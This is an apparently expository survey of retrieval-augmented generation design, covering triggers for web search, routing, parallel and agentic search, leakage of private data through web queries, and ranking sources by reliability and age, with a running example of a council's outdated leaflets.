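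On this measure, plain retrieval made results worse. GPT-4 Turbo on its own answered 33.5% of the questions correctly and 13.5% incorrectly, for a score of 20.0. With up to five web pages, it answered 35.9% correctly but 28.2% incorrectly, and its score fell to 7.7. The pages were often irrelevant, and the model used them anyway. Five commercial products did much better in 2024, with the best answering 62.6% of the questions perfectly, but they too were weakest on fast-changing facts.

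Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *DynaRAG*, put a trigger between the stored pages and the data services. A language model scores each page for relevance. If the best score reaches a threshold, the system answers from the pages. If not, another model, trained to write requests to software services, chooses a data service and queries it. Liang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 70B:

| Set-up | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
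|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 28.53% | 34.95% | 36.52% | −6.4 |
| Plain RAG with web pages | 34.23% | 43.09% | 22.68% | −8.9 |
| DynaRAG, web pages only | 29.12% | 25.33% | 45.55% | 3.8 |
| DynaRAG, web pages and data services | 41.00% | 22.09% | 36.91% | 18.9 |

The paper gives the gain from the data services as 6.77 points, but that is the gap between the full system and plain RAG. The gap between DynaRAG with and without the services is 11.88 points. With the trigger alone, the system was more cautious than plain RAG, giving fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. It became clearly better only once it could use the data services.

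Plain RAG had no access to the services, so a system that always queried them would be a fairer baseline. Yang and colleagues tested one with the same model, and it answered 37.5% of questions correctly and 29.2% incorrectly. That suggests the trigger helps, but the comparison is rough because the two teams' figures for the model alone differ by almost four points.

The services also had an advantage over a real web search. Yang and colleagues generated 1,984 of the questions from the kind of data that the services return, so the answers to those questions were there to find. Liang and colleagues don't break down their results by how fast the facts change, so the 41.00% doesn't show that the system handles fast-changing facts any better. They do acknowledge that if the relevance model wrongly accepts a stale page, the system never queries the live source.

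### Triggers that wait for an empty result

The simplest trigger for searching elsewhere is a first search that finds nothing. O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, tested one such trigger on a collection of 8,146 concepts, mostly written by a language model under O'Hare's direction. The system looks for words from the question in the concepts' titles. If no title matches, it can search the same collection by meaning, though O'Hare normally kept this switched off.

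O'Hare had a model reword 510 questions to avoid the words in the titles, and kept the 506 that passed a check. On average, the retrieved text contained 96.4% of the expected answer with the original wording and 32.8% with the new wording. For 326 of the reworded questions, it contained less than half of the answer. Only 2 of the 506 would have triggered a web search, because a question nearly always shares a word with some title, so the corpus search returned something, even if it was irrelevant.

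The rewording was deliberately hostile, so real users would cause fewer failures, but the trigger missed almost all the failures that did occur. O'Hare suggests basing the trigger on the strength of the match instead, or on whether keyword search and semantic search rank different entries highest.

If a search discards weak matches, an empty result can be a useful signal to try another search. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 vetted articles and declines to answer when it finds no sources. Its ordinary search returned nothing for 27.8% of 1,000 real queries. In those cases, a language model expands the query or writes a hypothetical answer to search with, and the system tries again. Retrying only after an empty search cut response time by 31.8% compared with always writing a hypothetical answer first, and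 slightly improved answer quality as graded by another model.

Hussain and Nielbo also tried to predict from the question alone which queries would need the extra step. They tested simple rules, several kinds of classifier, a fine-tuned language model and a method that predicted the quality of each search. None worked well on real queries, and the best classifier sent over 90% of them to the slow method. The question alone doesn't show whether a collection contains the answer, so the system has to search the collection to find out.

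Their tests with artificial questions were even more misleading. When a model wrote the questions from the articles, more than 90% appeared to need the language model's help, compared with 27.8% of real queries. Real users typed short phrases such as "human anatomy", which often match an article's title. A trigger set using generated questions could therefore fire several times too often.

When a search failed, both systems first searched the same collection in another way, and a combined system should probably do the same before it uses the web. O'Hare's meaning search raised the share of expected answers in the retrieved text from 32.8% to 59.6%, so much of the missing material was already in the collection. At the encyclopedia, searching with a hypothetical answer still found nothing for 13.6% of real queries, and a web search is easiest to justify for those.

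### Letting the model decide

Many chatbots let the model decide whether to search instead of using a fixed trigger. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. They then turned search off and repeated the prompts that had led to a search. Another model graded the answers for factuality on a scale up to 5.

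| Model | Prompts it searched for | Factuality with search | Factuality on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Two models can therefore differ almost sixfold in how often they search, and searching more didn't necessarily improve answers more. Claude's answers were slightly less factual with search but more complete. Small differences are weak evidence because the grader's scores were within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

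Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search, because the models scored best on prompts where they didn't search. But those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers didn't test whether searching would have improved the answers.

How often a model searches depends more on the choice of model than on its instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 prompts under its own instructions and 169 under o4-mini's.

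Reasoning effort also affects how often a model searches. Phukan and colleagues found that when a question depended on a recent death but didn't mention it, GPT-5.4 searched 41.5% of the time at low effort and 97.5% at high effort. A model upgrade or a cheaper setting can therefore change how often a council's system looks beyond its leaflets, even if nobody changes the search trigger.

Another option is to search when the model seems unsure. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small open models on questions such as who coaches a football team or chairs a company. A model that learned the previous coach's name gives it confidently, so uncertainty is a poor sign that an answer is outdated. When the system could look up only 20% of the questions, the best existing method caught 34% of the outdated answers, compared with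 about 20% for random choice.

They did better with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values, which caught 66% of the facts that had changed since the model's cutoff. The models apparently hold some information about which of their facts are out of date, but don't use it when they answer. The method needs access to those internal values, which rules out most commercial models. It also detects outdated facts that a model learned in training, and nobody seems to have tested it on documents in a corpus.

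### When an old entry becomes worse than a web page

To catch a stale entry, a trigger needs to use the entry's age and how quickly that kind of fact changes. The calculation below shows how it could do so, using assumed inputs.

Suppose an entry was right with probability r_c when an editor wrote or last checked it, and the fact changes at random, λ times a year on average. The probability that the fact hasn't changed after a years is exp(−λa), so the probability that the entry is still right is

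r_c · exp(−λa)

Suppose also that a page found by web search today is right with probability r_w. The web is the better choice once r_c · exp(−λa) falls below r_w. Dividing both sides by r_c, taking logarithms and rearranging gives the break-even age:

a > ln(r_c / r_w) / λ

With r_c = 0.98 and r_w = 0.85, the logarithm is 0.142. If the fact changes about once in 50 years (λ = 0.02), the entry is the better choice for 0.142 / 0.02, or about 7 years. That period falls to 3.4 months if the fact changes every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and to 4 days if it changes monthly (λ = 12). The table shows how the period varies with the quality of the web results, with r_c still at 0.98.

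| How often the fact changes | Web page right 70% of the time | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | 17 years | 7 years | 19 months |
| Every two years | 8 months | 3.4 months | 3 weeks |
| Every month | 10 days | 4 days | 1 day |

When deciding whether to search, how often a fact changes matters much more than exactly how reliable the web is. If the sofa charge changes every two years on average, a three-year-old leaflet has only a 22% chance of being right, so a search is worthwhile even if the web is mediocre. If a telephone number changes once in 50 years, a three-year-old entry is still 92% likely to be right, so the system should use it without searching.

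The value of r_w can't be the same for every question. It would be high for the council's own price page and very low for an anonymous forum post or a subject in a data void. The web page may also be old. If it is d years old, and r_w is now the probability that it was right when written, then its chance of still being right also shrinks, by a factor of exp(−λd), and the break-even age becomes

a > d + ln(r_c / r_w) / λ

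The choice therefore depends on how much older the entry is than the page. For a charge that changes every two years, a leaflet last checked six months ago is a worse source than an equally reliable page from today, but a better one than an 85% reliable page that is a year old.

Editors can use the same numbers to decide how often to check their entries, since each check resets a to zero. Under these assumptions, monthly checks would keep the sofa charge well within its 3.4 months. A fact that changes every month would need checking every few days, so it may make more sense to leave such facts out of the corpus and always search the web for them.

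Estimating λ is the hard part. A single value for the whole corpus would fail for the same reason as a fixed age limit. In an example from *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a uniform lifetime of 90 days ranks a patient's blood pressure readings from about 100 days ago above a genetic test result from 160 days ago that is still true. Giving each kind of fact its own lifetime corrects the ranking.

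A fact's history is one guide to how often it changes. Elbadry and colleagues used the formula 1 − exp(−ρt) to estimate the chance that a fact had changed, where ρ is the number of changes per year before the model's cutoff and t is the time since. In a separate test with a 20% limit on lookups, the formula caught 49% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for the best measure of the model's uncertainty and 63% for their classifier. That's a good result for a formula that needs only a list of past dates, but it missed about half of the outdated facts. It was no better than chance for the 8% of questions about facts with no recorded change. For those, a builder could use the rate of similar entries, such as all the council's charges.

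Counting edits to a web page would be easier, but it overestimates how fast the facts on the page change. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) describes a system that stores past answers and reuses them only while the estimated risk of staleness is low. The system uses the same kind of decay curve, fitted to how often pages changed over a week. Pages about supposedly timeless facts had a half-life of 22 days, or a λ of about 11.5 a year. In the table above, that would put the date of a historic battle next to facts that change every month. When a small language model compared 396 changed pages with the questions they had helped to answer, it judged that only 34.3% of the changes affected the answer.

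The approach still worked well as a trigger for new searches. After 24 hours, the system avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of the answers it reused came from pages that had since changed. A simpler store, with a fixed expiry time for each class of question, avoided 72% of searches, and 14.9% of its reused answers came from changed pages. The 3.3% and 14.9% figures overstate the harm because they count every edit to a page as a change.

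The assumption that facts change at random also fails for many of the entries a public body cares about. A council that reviews its charges every April is very unlikely to change them in June, so an entry checked in May is probably correct until the end of March but may be out of date from 1 April. The trigger doesn't need a rate of change for such entries. If the editor has recorded the end of the validity interval, the system can search the web as soon as that date has passed.

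## Searching the corpus and the web together

A fallback design such as Corrective RAG searches the web only when a trigger is activated, and an outdated leaflet often won't activate it. Three other designs work without a trigger. A router reads the question and picks a source before any search. Parallel search sends every question to both sources and then selects from the results. An agent searches, reads the results, and decides what to search next.

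### Choosing a source from the question

A router receives the question, usually with a short description of each source, and returns the names of one or more sources to search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes routers that follow fixed rules, use a trained classifier, or ask a language model to choose. A council could start with a rule that sends any question containing "today" to the web. Routing takes the least compute of the three designs, because even a language model adds only one short call and the system then usually runs a single search.

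The weakness is that the router chooses before it has seen any documents. As the Danish encyclopedia's queries showed, you can rarely tell from a question alone whether a collection contains the answer. If the router sends the sofa question to the leaflets, the model won't receive the council's current price page.

Descriptions of the sources help a router choose among them only when the sources hold different things. Romero and Karypis (2026) tested this in *Wayfinder* using an F1 score, which is high only when a router names the sources a question needs and few others. With five distinct sources (emails, chat, a wiki, code and an issue tracker), a router that compared the question with each description scored 98.9 out of 100. They then divided each of two large collections into 50 similar parts, and the best existing routers scored 33.0 on one collection and 31.0 on the other.

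Their own router scored 47.7 and 64.7 on the divided collections, and 86.6 on the five distinct sources. When the agent answers a question, the router stores each document the agent cited, along with the question and the source. For a new question, it looks up similar stored documents and recommends the sources they came from. The agent can still search elsewhere, so a wrong recommendation does less damage.

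None of these sources was the live web. The council publishes its prices both in leaflets and on the web, so the two overlap in much the same way as the divided collections. Learning from citations is also risky here, because a citation shows which document the model used, not whether it was a good one. If the model often cited forum posts, the router would learn to send more questions to the web.

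### Searching both every time

With parallel search, the system only has to choose which passages the model will read once the results arrive. The drawback is that it runs a web search for every question, including those the corpus could have answered. *HierSearch* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) gives times of about 0.04 seconds for a local corpus search and 2.3 seconds for a web search, plus 3.2 seconds for each page the system opens.

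They also measured the gain from adding web search by running existing systems with a local corpus alone, then sending the same queries to the web as well. The six question sets cover general knowledge (MuSiQue, HotpotQA and Natural Questions), Chinese finance (OmniEval) and biomedicine (BioASQ and PubMedQA). The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference for two of the systems: R1-Searcher, a small model trained to search a local corpus, and the general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

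| Question set | R1-Searcher, corpus | R1-Searcher, corpus and web | DeepSeek-R1, corpus | DeepSeek-R1, corpus and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 44.50% | 46.50% | 26.00% | 26.50% |
| HotpotQA | 48.25% | 47.75% | 29.75% | 28.50% |
| Natural Questions | 44.50% | 44.75% | 28.50% | 23.75% |
| OmniEval | 2.93% | 2.67% | 0.80% | 1.07% |
| BioASQ | 34.12% | 33.82% | 6.18% | 4.41% |
| PubMedQA | 64.00% | 66.25% | 41.00% | 40.25% |

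Across these and two other systems, adding the web raised the score in 14 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 9. Many of the changes are too small to mean much. R1-Searcher's half-point loss on HotpotQA is two questions out of 400, while DeepSeek-R1's loss on Natural Questions is 19 questions.

The test also left little room for web search to help. For five of the six sets, Tan and colleagues built the corpus from passages related to the questions, mixed with similar but unhelpful ones. Web search would help more with a corpus that has real gaps, such as the Icelandic archive.

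### Retrieving first and selecting afterwards

*RealRoute* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a router with parallel search. It splits a complicated question into smaller ones and inserts each answer into the next question. For each smaller question, it fetches the best matches from every source. A language model predicts which source will be most useful, but the prediction only sets how many passages each source can contribute, with a higher limit for the preferred source.

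Suppose the quotas are four passages from the preferred source and two from the other. If the router wrongly selects the leaflets as the preferred source, two web passages still get through, and one may be the council's price page. The system then ranks the remaining passages and keeps as many as fit within a fixed limit. It can rank them by relevance score, by a language model's relevance rating, or by position in each source's result list. Positions are useful when the sources calculate their scores differently, as a search engine and a vector database do. If the answering model classifies the evidence as insufficient, the system tries again with a different preference.

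The baseline was DeepSieve, an earlier system that commits to one source for each subquestion. With GPT-4o, exact matches rose from 49.3% to 53.7% when the two sources were both parts of Wikipedia. With three sources on different subjects, they rose from 52.3% to 53.0%, and with four they did not change. With GPT-4o-mini, the differences in the same three settings were +1.9, −0.3 and +0.3 points.

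Searching everywhere therefore helped mainly where the sources were similar, which is also where Romero and Karypis found that descriptions fail. But the 49.3% comes from the DeepSieve paper rather than a new run, so differences in set-up could explain some of the largest gain. All the sources were fixed collections, so the results don't show how the method would handle weak web pages.

Liu and colleagues call the method "retrieve-then-verify", but the selection step checks relevance and the later step checks whether the evidence is sufficient, so the old sofa leaflet would pass both.

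### An agent that decides at every step

An agent chooses each search after reading the last result, so it can follow up on gaps it discovers, which neither a router nor a single parallel search can do. The time and compute it needs vary from question to question, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

Tan and colleagues first tried a single agent with all the tools. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent learned to prefer the corpus, where answers were easier to find. Late in training, only 18.5% of its searches used the web tools, so it got little practice with them.

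HierSearch splits the work among three agents, each built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5:

- The local agent searches text passages and a knowledge graph, and can fetch passages that mention a given entry in the graph.
- The web agent queries a search engine and opens pages, from which it receives only the parts relevant to its query.
- The planner never searches directly. It calls the local agent, the web agent or both, and writes the final answer.

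Training has two stages. The local and web agents first learn separately, each with only its own tools. The planner then learns to use the two trained agents. All three use the same reward R:

- R = 0 if the output has the wrong format
- R = 0.1 × t / T if the format is right but the answer shares no words with the reference
- R = F1 if the answer shares at least one word with the reference

Here t is the number of kinds of tool the agent used and T is the number available. The second line gives a small reward for trying more tools, which keeps an agent from giving up on the harder ones. F1 in this case measures word overlap:

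F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

where p is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and r is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

This reward can favour a stale answer. If the reference is "£35 per item", the answer "£35" has p = 1 and r = 1/3, for a reward of 0.5, while the outdated answer "£20 per item" has p = r = 2/3, for a reward of 0.67. This doesn't happen when the reference is a single word, but anyone training such a system on prices or dates would need a stricter reward. The formula also doesn't account for the age or quality of the sources.

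### Passing on evidence without conclusions

Tan and colleagues put a filter between the planner and the other two agents because of problems they found without one. When the planner read everything the agents wrote, it copied their conclusions instead of reasoning independently. Reading everything also buried the useful passages among irrelevant ones and spread the agents' invented claims.

The filter first compares the passages from each search with what the agent wrote next in its reasoning, and keeps the most similar ones, up to a fixed percentage. It then compares the remaining passages with the agent's conclusion and keeps a percentage of those. If the planner called both agents, this second step uses both conclusions together. The planner receives only the selected passages, each labelled with its source.

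In the council's system, the local agent might conclude from a leaflet that collection costs £20, while the web agent might conclude from the price page that it costs £35. The planner would receive the line from each source but not the agents' conclusions, so it would have to weigh the two lines itself.

The filter improved exact matches by 0.75 to 4.75 points, depending on the question set. The agents still have some influence, because their reasoning determines which passages the filter keeps. If the web agent overlooked an important page, the filter would probably drop it too.

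### What HierSearch gained

The table compares HierSearch with the best existing system of each kind, and with the single agent that had all the tools.

| Question set | Best, corpus only | Best, web only | Best, parallel | Single agent, all tools | HierSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 44.50% | 30.75% | 46.50% | 46.00% | 53.00% |
| OmniEval | 8.53% | 3.20% | 9.33% | 7.73% | 10.67% |
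| BioASQ | 34.12% | 33.24% | 33.82% | 39.41% | 49.94% |
| Natural Questions | 47.50% | 41.50% | 48.25% | 47.75% | 57.00% |
| HotpotQA | 49.50% | 43.50% | 47.75% | 42.00% | 53.25% |
| PubMedQA | 68.50% | 65.00% | 71.25% | 67.50% | 71.75% |

HierSearch came first on all six sets, although its half-point lead on PubMedQA amounts to only two questions. Its training questions came from the first three sets, so the last three better test how well the method carries over to new sets.

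Most of the gain seems to come from searching the corpus better, not from combining it with the web. When Tan and colleagues disabled the web agent, the score fell by only 0.8 to 5.5 points, and HierSearch still beat the best parallel system on five of the six sets. Disabling the local agent lowered the score by 6.75 to 23.25 points. These corpora were built to contain the answers, and none of the sets tests whether a system can find newer information.

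The separate training taught the agents to use the web. On Natural Questions, the correct answer appeared in HierSearch's web results for 81% of questions, compared with 24% for the single agent. But the planner didn't always use what the agents found. When the local results contained the correct answer, the planner's final answer matched the reference only 59% of the time.

On MuSiQue, HierSearch took an estimated 14.8 seconds per question, compared with 8.8 for R1-Searcher with parallel search. It ran about half as many web searches (1.06 against 2.13), but it also opened pages, which took nearly half of its time.

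### Questions that need both sources

In most of these tests, one good source was enough, but each of the 100 research tasks in *DRBench* (2025) needs both a company's private files and a public web page. In one task, a fictional grocery chain, Lee's Market, wants to know how it can use FSMA 204, a US food-tracing rule, to improve food safety and customer trust. The agent has to find facts about the rule on the web and about the company in its emails, spreadsheets and chats, then write a report. A language model checks how many of the expected facts appear in the report.

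OpenAI's Deep Research with GPT-5 did best, finding 42.0% of the expected facts, while Google's Gemini found 40.9%. Both received the company's files directly. DRBench's own agent, also using GPT-5, found up to 39.7% when given the files and up to 37.5% when it had to search the company's applications for them. These are 2025 systems, and current ones would probably do better.

The agents did worst on the web search part of the tasks. No model found the required public facts when run with DRBench's own agent. For the FSMA 204 task, the agents searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices" instead of the rule's name, which was in the question. They apparently didn't detect that the company's files lacked the information.

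Some questions are harder still because the system needs a fact from one source to search the other. Suppose a resident asks whether a strike will affect the sofa collection. The leaflet names the collection contractor, and the agent must then search the news for that contractor. Parallel search fails here because the first web query can't contain a name that the system hasn't found yet.

*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) tests agents on questions that need both a database and the web. On the 120 hardest, GPT-5 solved 54.2% at least once in eight attempts, but only 27.4% of its individual attempts succeeded. It solved 77.5% of the questions where it could search each source separately and compare the lists, but 40% to 45% of those where it had to carry a result from one source to the other. In a typical failure, the agent found the right company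 in the database, then searched the web too broadly and returned a prominent story about a different company.

Training a model on each source separately doesn't teach it to carry a result from one source to the other. *HybridResearcher* (Yoon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 questions, counting a question as solved if the model got it right at least once in eight attempts. The model solved 30.8% before training, 31.7% after training on database questions, 15.8% after training on web questions, and 29.2% after training on a mixture of the two. After training on questions that required carrying a result between sources, it solved 60.8%.

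The researchers had to check that their training questions needed both the database and the web. In an early version, 79.5% of the example solutions that reached the correct answer had never run a substantive database query, because the model already knew the facts. A builder who tests a combined system only by its final answers could miss this problem.

### What web queries give away

To look up the strike, the agent has to put the contractor's name into a web query, which the search provider can read. This is harmless when the name comes from a public leaflet, but a query based on a hospital's or company's private files can reveal what is in them.

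Routers and parallel search avoid most of this risk if the system writes the web query before it reads any private document. The user's question may still contain something sensitive, but the files stay private. An agent that reads the files before searching the web lacks this protection.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured the leakage with 1,001 chains of questions, 790 of which need both private files and the web. Each answer becomes part of the next question. In one example, the agent finds that Lee's Market's online traffic grew 15% in 2020. The next question depends on that figure, so the agent searches the web for something else that involves 15%. No single query states the company's growth, but someone who sees the queries in order can work it out.

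A second language model acted as the observer. It was given only the web queries and tried to answer questions about the private files or make true statements about them. Gurung and colleagues counted a chain as leaking if at least one of the observer's answers or statements was fully or partly right.

A privacy warning in the prompt reduced leakage by the small model Qwen3-4B only slightly, from 34.0% to 25.5% of chains, mostly because the model searched less. Training the model only to answer correctly made leakage much worse because it learned to search more.

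| Version of Qwen3-4B | Whole chain correct | Chains that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for correct answers only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for correct answers and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all names removed from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

The privacy training adds a penalty for revealing queries. A classifier estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks something. For each new batch of queries w, with W standing for the recent queries including w, the training calculates two costs:

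direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

combined cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The agent's penalty is the larger of a direct and a combined penalty. Suppose the new batch of queries has a leak probability of 0.3 alone, the earlier queries have 0.4, and all of them together have 0.8. The direct penalty is 0, but the combined penalty is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The agent is therefore penalized for a query that looks harmless alone but is likely to leak information when combined with the earlier ones.

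The trained model protected privacy by writing its web queries differently. It made more of them per chain than before training (5.1, up from 3.8), but the share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

The 6.5% figure depends on how capable the observer is. On a sample of 100 chains, Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, found leaks in 52.0% before privacy training and 14.3% after, compared with 38.3% and 7.3% for the original observer. However, the test assumes the observer sees every query for one task in order, while a real search provider might see them mixed with other people's. The company files came from only three invented companies, and the researchers tried the training only on small models.

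## Ranking and restricting sources by reliability and age

Searches usually return more documents than the model should read, and some are old or come from unreliable sources. Relevance scores don't measure reliability or age, so the builder has to add another control. The simplest is a prompt instruction to prefer reputable websites. Search tools also accept lists of allowed or blocked sites, and a builder who runs the search can weight each document by its source and age.

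### Asking the model to prefer good sources

The prompt for the Icelandic web mode included a list of websites to prefer, but reviewers still flagged a source in 35% of the answers. To test the list's effect, Einarsson and colleagues had the same Gemini model answer the 287 questions twice more, once with the list and once without. A few requests failed, leaving 275 answers with the list and 274 without.

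The model cited listed websites more often with the list (21% of 1,183 citations) than without it (12% of 1,330), but most citations still went to unlisted websites. These figures measure only how far the model followed the list. Nobody reviewed the pages, and an unlisted website isn't necessarily a bad one.

The effect is probably small because a prompt can change only the model's queries and its choice among the results. The search engine still determines which pages each query returns.

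The researchers' set-up seems to have affected the political lean of the cited outlets' audiences more than the list did. They used a 2024 national survey to compare the politics of each news outlet's audience with those of the whole population. In the main run, the outlets the model cited had audiences to the right of the population on average. In the experiment, the average matched the population almost exactly, with or without the list. The main run and the experiment used the same model, questions and search tool, and differed only in timing and in the format for collecting citations. Builders who have checked a system's sources therefore need to check them again after changing the output format.

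A second model can also screen the search results, so that the pages it drops never reach the model that writes the answer. In *HiFi-RAG* (Nuengsigkapian, 2025), a cheap Gemini model reads each result's address, title and preview and picks the pages to open. This removed a third of the pages. On 100 questions about recent events, word overlap with the reference answers rose only from 0.292 to 0.297, where 1 is a perfect match. The model is prompted to pick pages that would help to answer the question, so it filters mainly for relevance. A builder could also prompt it to consider what kind of page each result is, since an address or title often shows that a page is an opinion piece.

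### Domain filters in search tools

A domain filter is a list of websites that a search must stay within or avoid. Anthropic and OpenAI both support such lists in the search tools they sell to developers, who can send a different list with each request.

According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a request can contain an allowed list or a blocked list but not both. An entry covers all of a site's subdomains and can also cover just one section of a site. This would help with sites like the Icelandic news site Vísir, where the only content flagged as untrustworthy was opinion pieces by the public, which the site keeps separate from its own reporting. If those pieces share a path in their web addresses, a builder could block them and keep the news. But Anthropic's separate tool for opening pages matches only whole domains, so an entry for one section has no effect there, and the model might still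 open a blocked opinion piece if it came across the link.

OpenAI's *Web search* accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains, and each entry also covers its subdomains. The filters work only with the current version of the search tool. OpenAI also offers a mode that uses only stored pages, which makes results less current than those of live search.

A filter may let through sites it should exclude. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports that blocked sites appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases. This is only one developer's report, and the sources include pages that the model consulted but didn't cite. Still, a hospital that must never use a certain site should have its own code check the list of sources before showing an answer.

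Restricting search to a few sites can help a lot when those sites are known to have the answers. Limiting Perplexity's models to two neurology websites raised their accuracy by 8 to 18 points. For a question about the price of a sofa collection, a council's system could search only the council's website, since the council sets the price. The same filter would hide news of a strike that the council hadn't yet announced. The system could choose which sites to search based on the type of question, but it would then depend on classifying the question correctly.

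### Weighting sources in the ranking

A source prior is a more gradual control than a filter. It lowers a weak source's position in the ranking but doesn't exclude it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a prior for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × source prior

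The priors were set by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-written text.

The researchers tested the method with ten questions on 120 health documents, including ten they wrote to be misleading. For each question, the system fetched the 15 most similar documents, reordered them, and kept five. The share of relevant documents among the five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of misleading ones fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and for two questions it rose.

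The first result is weaker than it looks because relevance depended only on whether a document's topic matched the question, and a source prior contains no information about topics. The gain must have come from the make-up of the collection, where documents on the right topic apparently tended to come from highly rated types of source.

The second result is surprising because the penalty is so large. A misleading AI-written document with a similarity of 0.85 scores 0.26, while a government page with a similarity of 0.30 scores 0.27. Misleading documents could stay in the top five only if the 15 candidates included few from better sources. The same problem would occur with a subject in a data void, where the search finds few good pages for the prior to promote.

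The test also assumes that weak sources are labelled. Every misleading document in the main test had an "AI-generated" or "user-generated" label, but Allaham and Diakopoulos found that machine-written web pages rarely have one. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried giving misleading documents the labels of better sources, as anyone planting pages would try to do, and the prior was then less effective at keeping them out.

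*MIRAGE* (2026) gives the source less influence by adding its prior to the score instead of multiplying the score by it. The system scores claims rather than documents, and agreement between independent sources counts most. The first independent source that supports a claim adds log 2 (about 0.69), while moving from the least to the most trusted website adds at most 0.35. This keeps a false claim from outscoring others only because it appears on a reputable site.

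It also means that two weak pages can outrank an authoritative one. Suppose the council's price page has a trust of 0.90 and no other page repeats its figure of £35. A forum post with a trust of 0.20 gives the price as £45, and another page has copied it. The trust prior is halved, so the council's claim scores 0.45 and the forum's scores 0.79 (0.10 from trust and 0.69 from agreement), ignoring a small term for search rank. Agreement is useful evidence about a news event that several people saw, but the council's own page is better evidence of a price the council sets.

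### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

Priors set by hand are guesses about whole categories of source. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the reliability of each source from how often it agrees with the others:

1. A model turns claims in the documents into questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?"
2. The system answers each question separately from each source's documents. If the documents don't support an answer, it records "I don't know".
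3. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the answer with the most total weight wins.
4. A source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know". Its new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 until the weights stop changing.

In one example, six sources were queried for the return date of season 8 of the television series *Shameless*. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no date. A simple majority vote would choose 2018, but weighting the votes by estimated reliability selected 2017, the correct answer. The two sources for 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 in total. The source for 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34.

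When a user asks a question, the system queries sources from the most to the least reliable and stops once four have given an answer. With 1,000 simulated sources, this used 99% less text than querying all of them, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 68.9% when the system used the four most reliable sources without checking whether they covered the question.

They also tried the method on real sources, using claims by two politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated and posts by an X account that shares breaking news. The system checked each claim against the top 20 Google News results.

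| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | True reliability | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| Account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates rank the sources in the right order and are close, although they are too low for the two better sources. The account on X was hardest to judge because few other sources had covered its recent posts. Hwang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with specialised subjects, and note that a normally reliable source can suddenly become unreliable, for example if someone hacks its account.

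Cross-checking is also less suited to a system that has to be current, because the first source to report a change disagrees with all the others. If the council raises its price and five websites still show the old one, cross-checking would count the council's correct page as wrong and the five outdated pages as right. The system should therefore leave fast-changing facts out of the questions it uses to estimate reliability.

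People can provide some of the judgements instead. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start with a few documents that people have marked as reliable or unreliable. They link documents that support each other, share a source or contradict each other. The system then gives every document a trust score between 0 and 1, so that supporting documents get similar scores and the scores of two contradictory documents add up to about 1. An editor who marks the council's price page as reliable therefore also lowers the score of a post that contradicts it.

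The approach needs far less human work than vetting every page, but it doesn't separate source quality from currency. The old and new leaflets should get similar scores because they come from the same body, but different scores because they contradict each other. Half of the test questions had planted false documents, and for two of the three question sets the researchers put these in source groups of their own, so marking one planted document would have helped to expose the others. A real website that mixes good and bad pages would be harder to handle.

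### Scoring statements instead of documents

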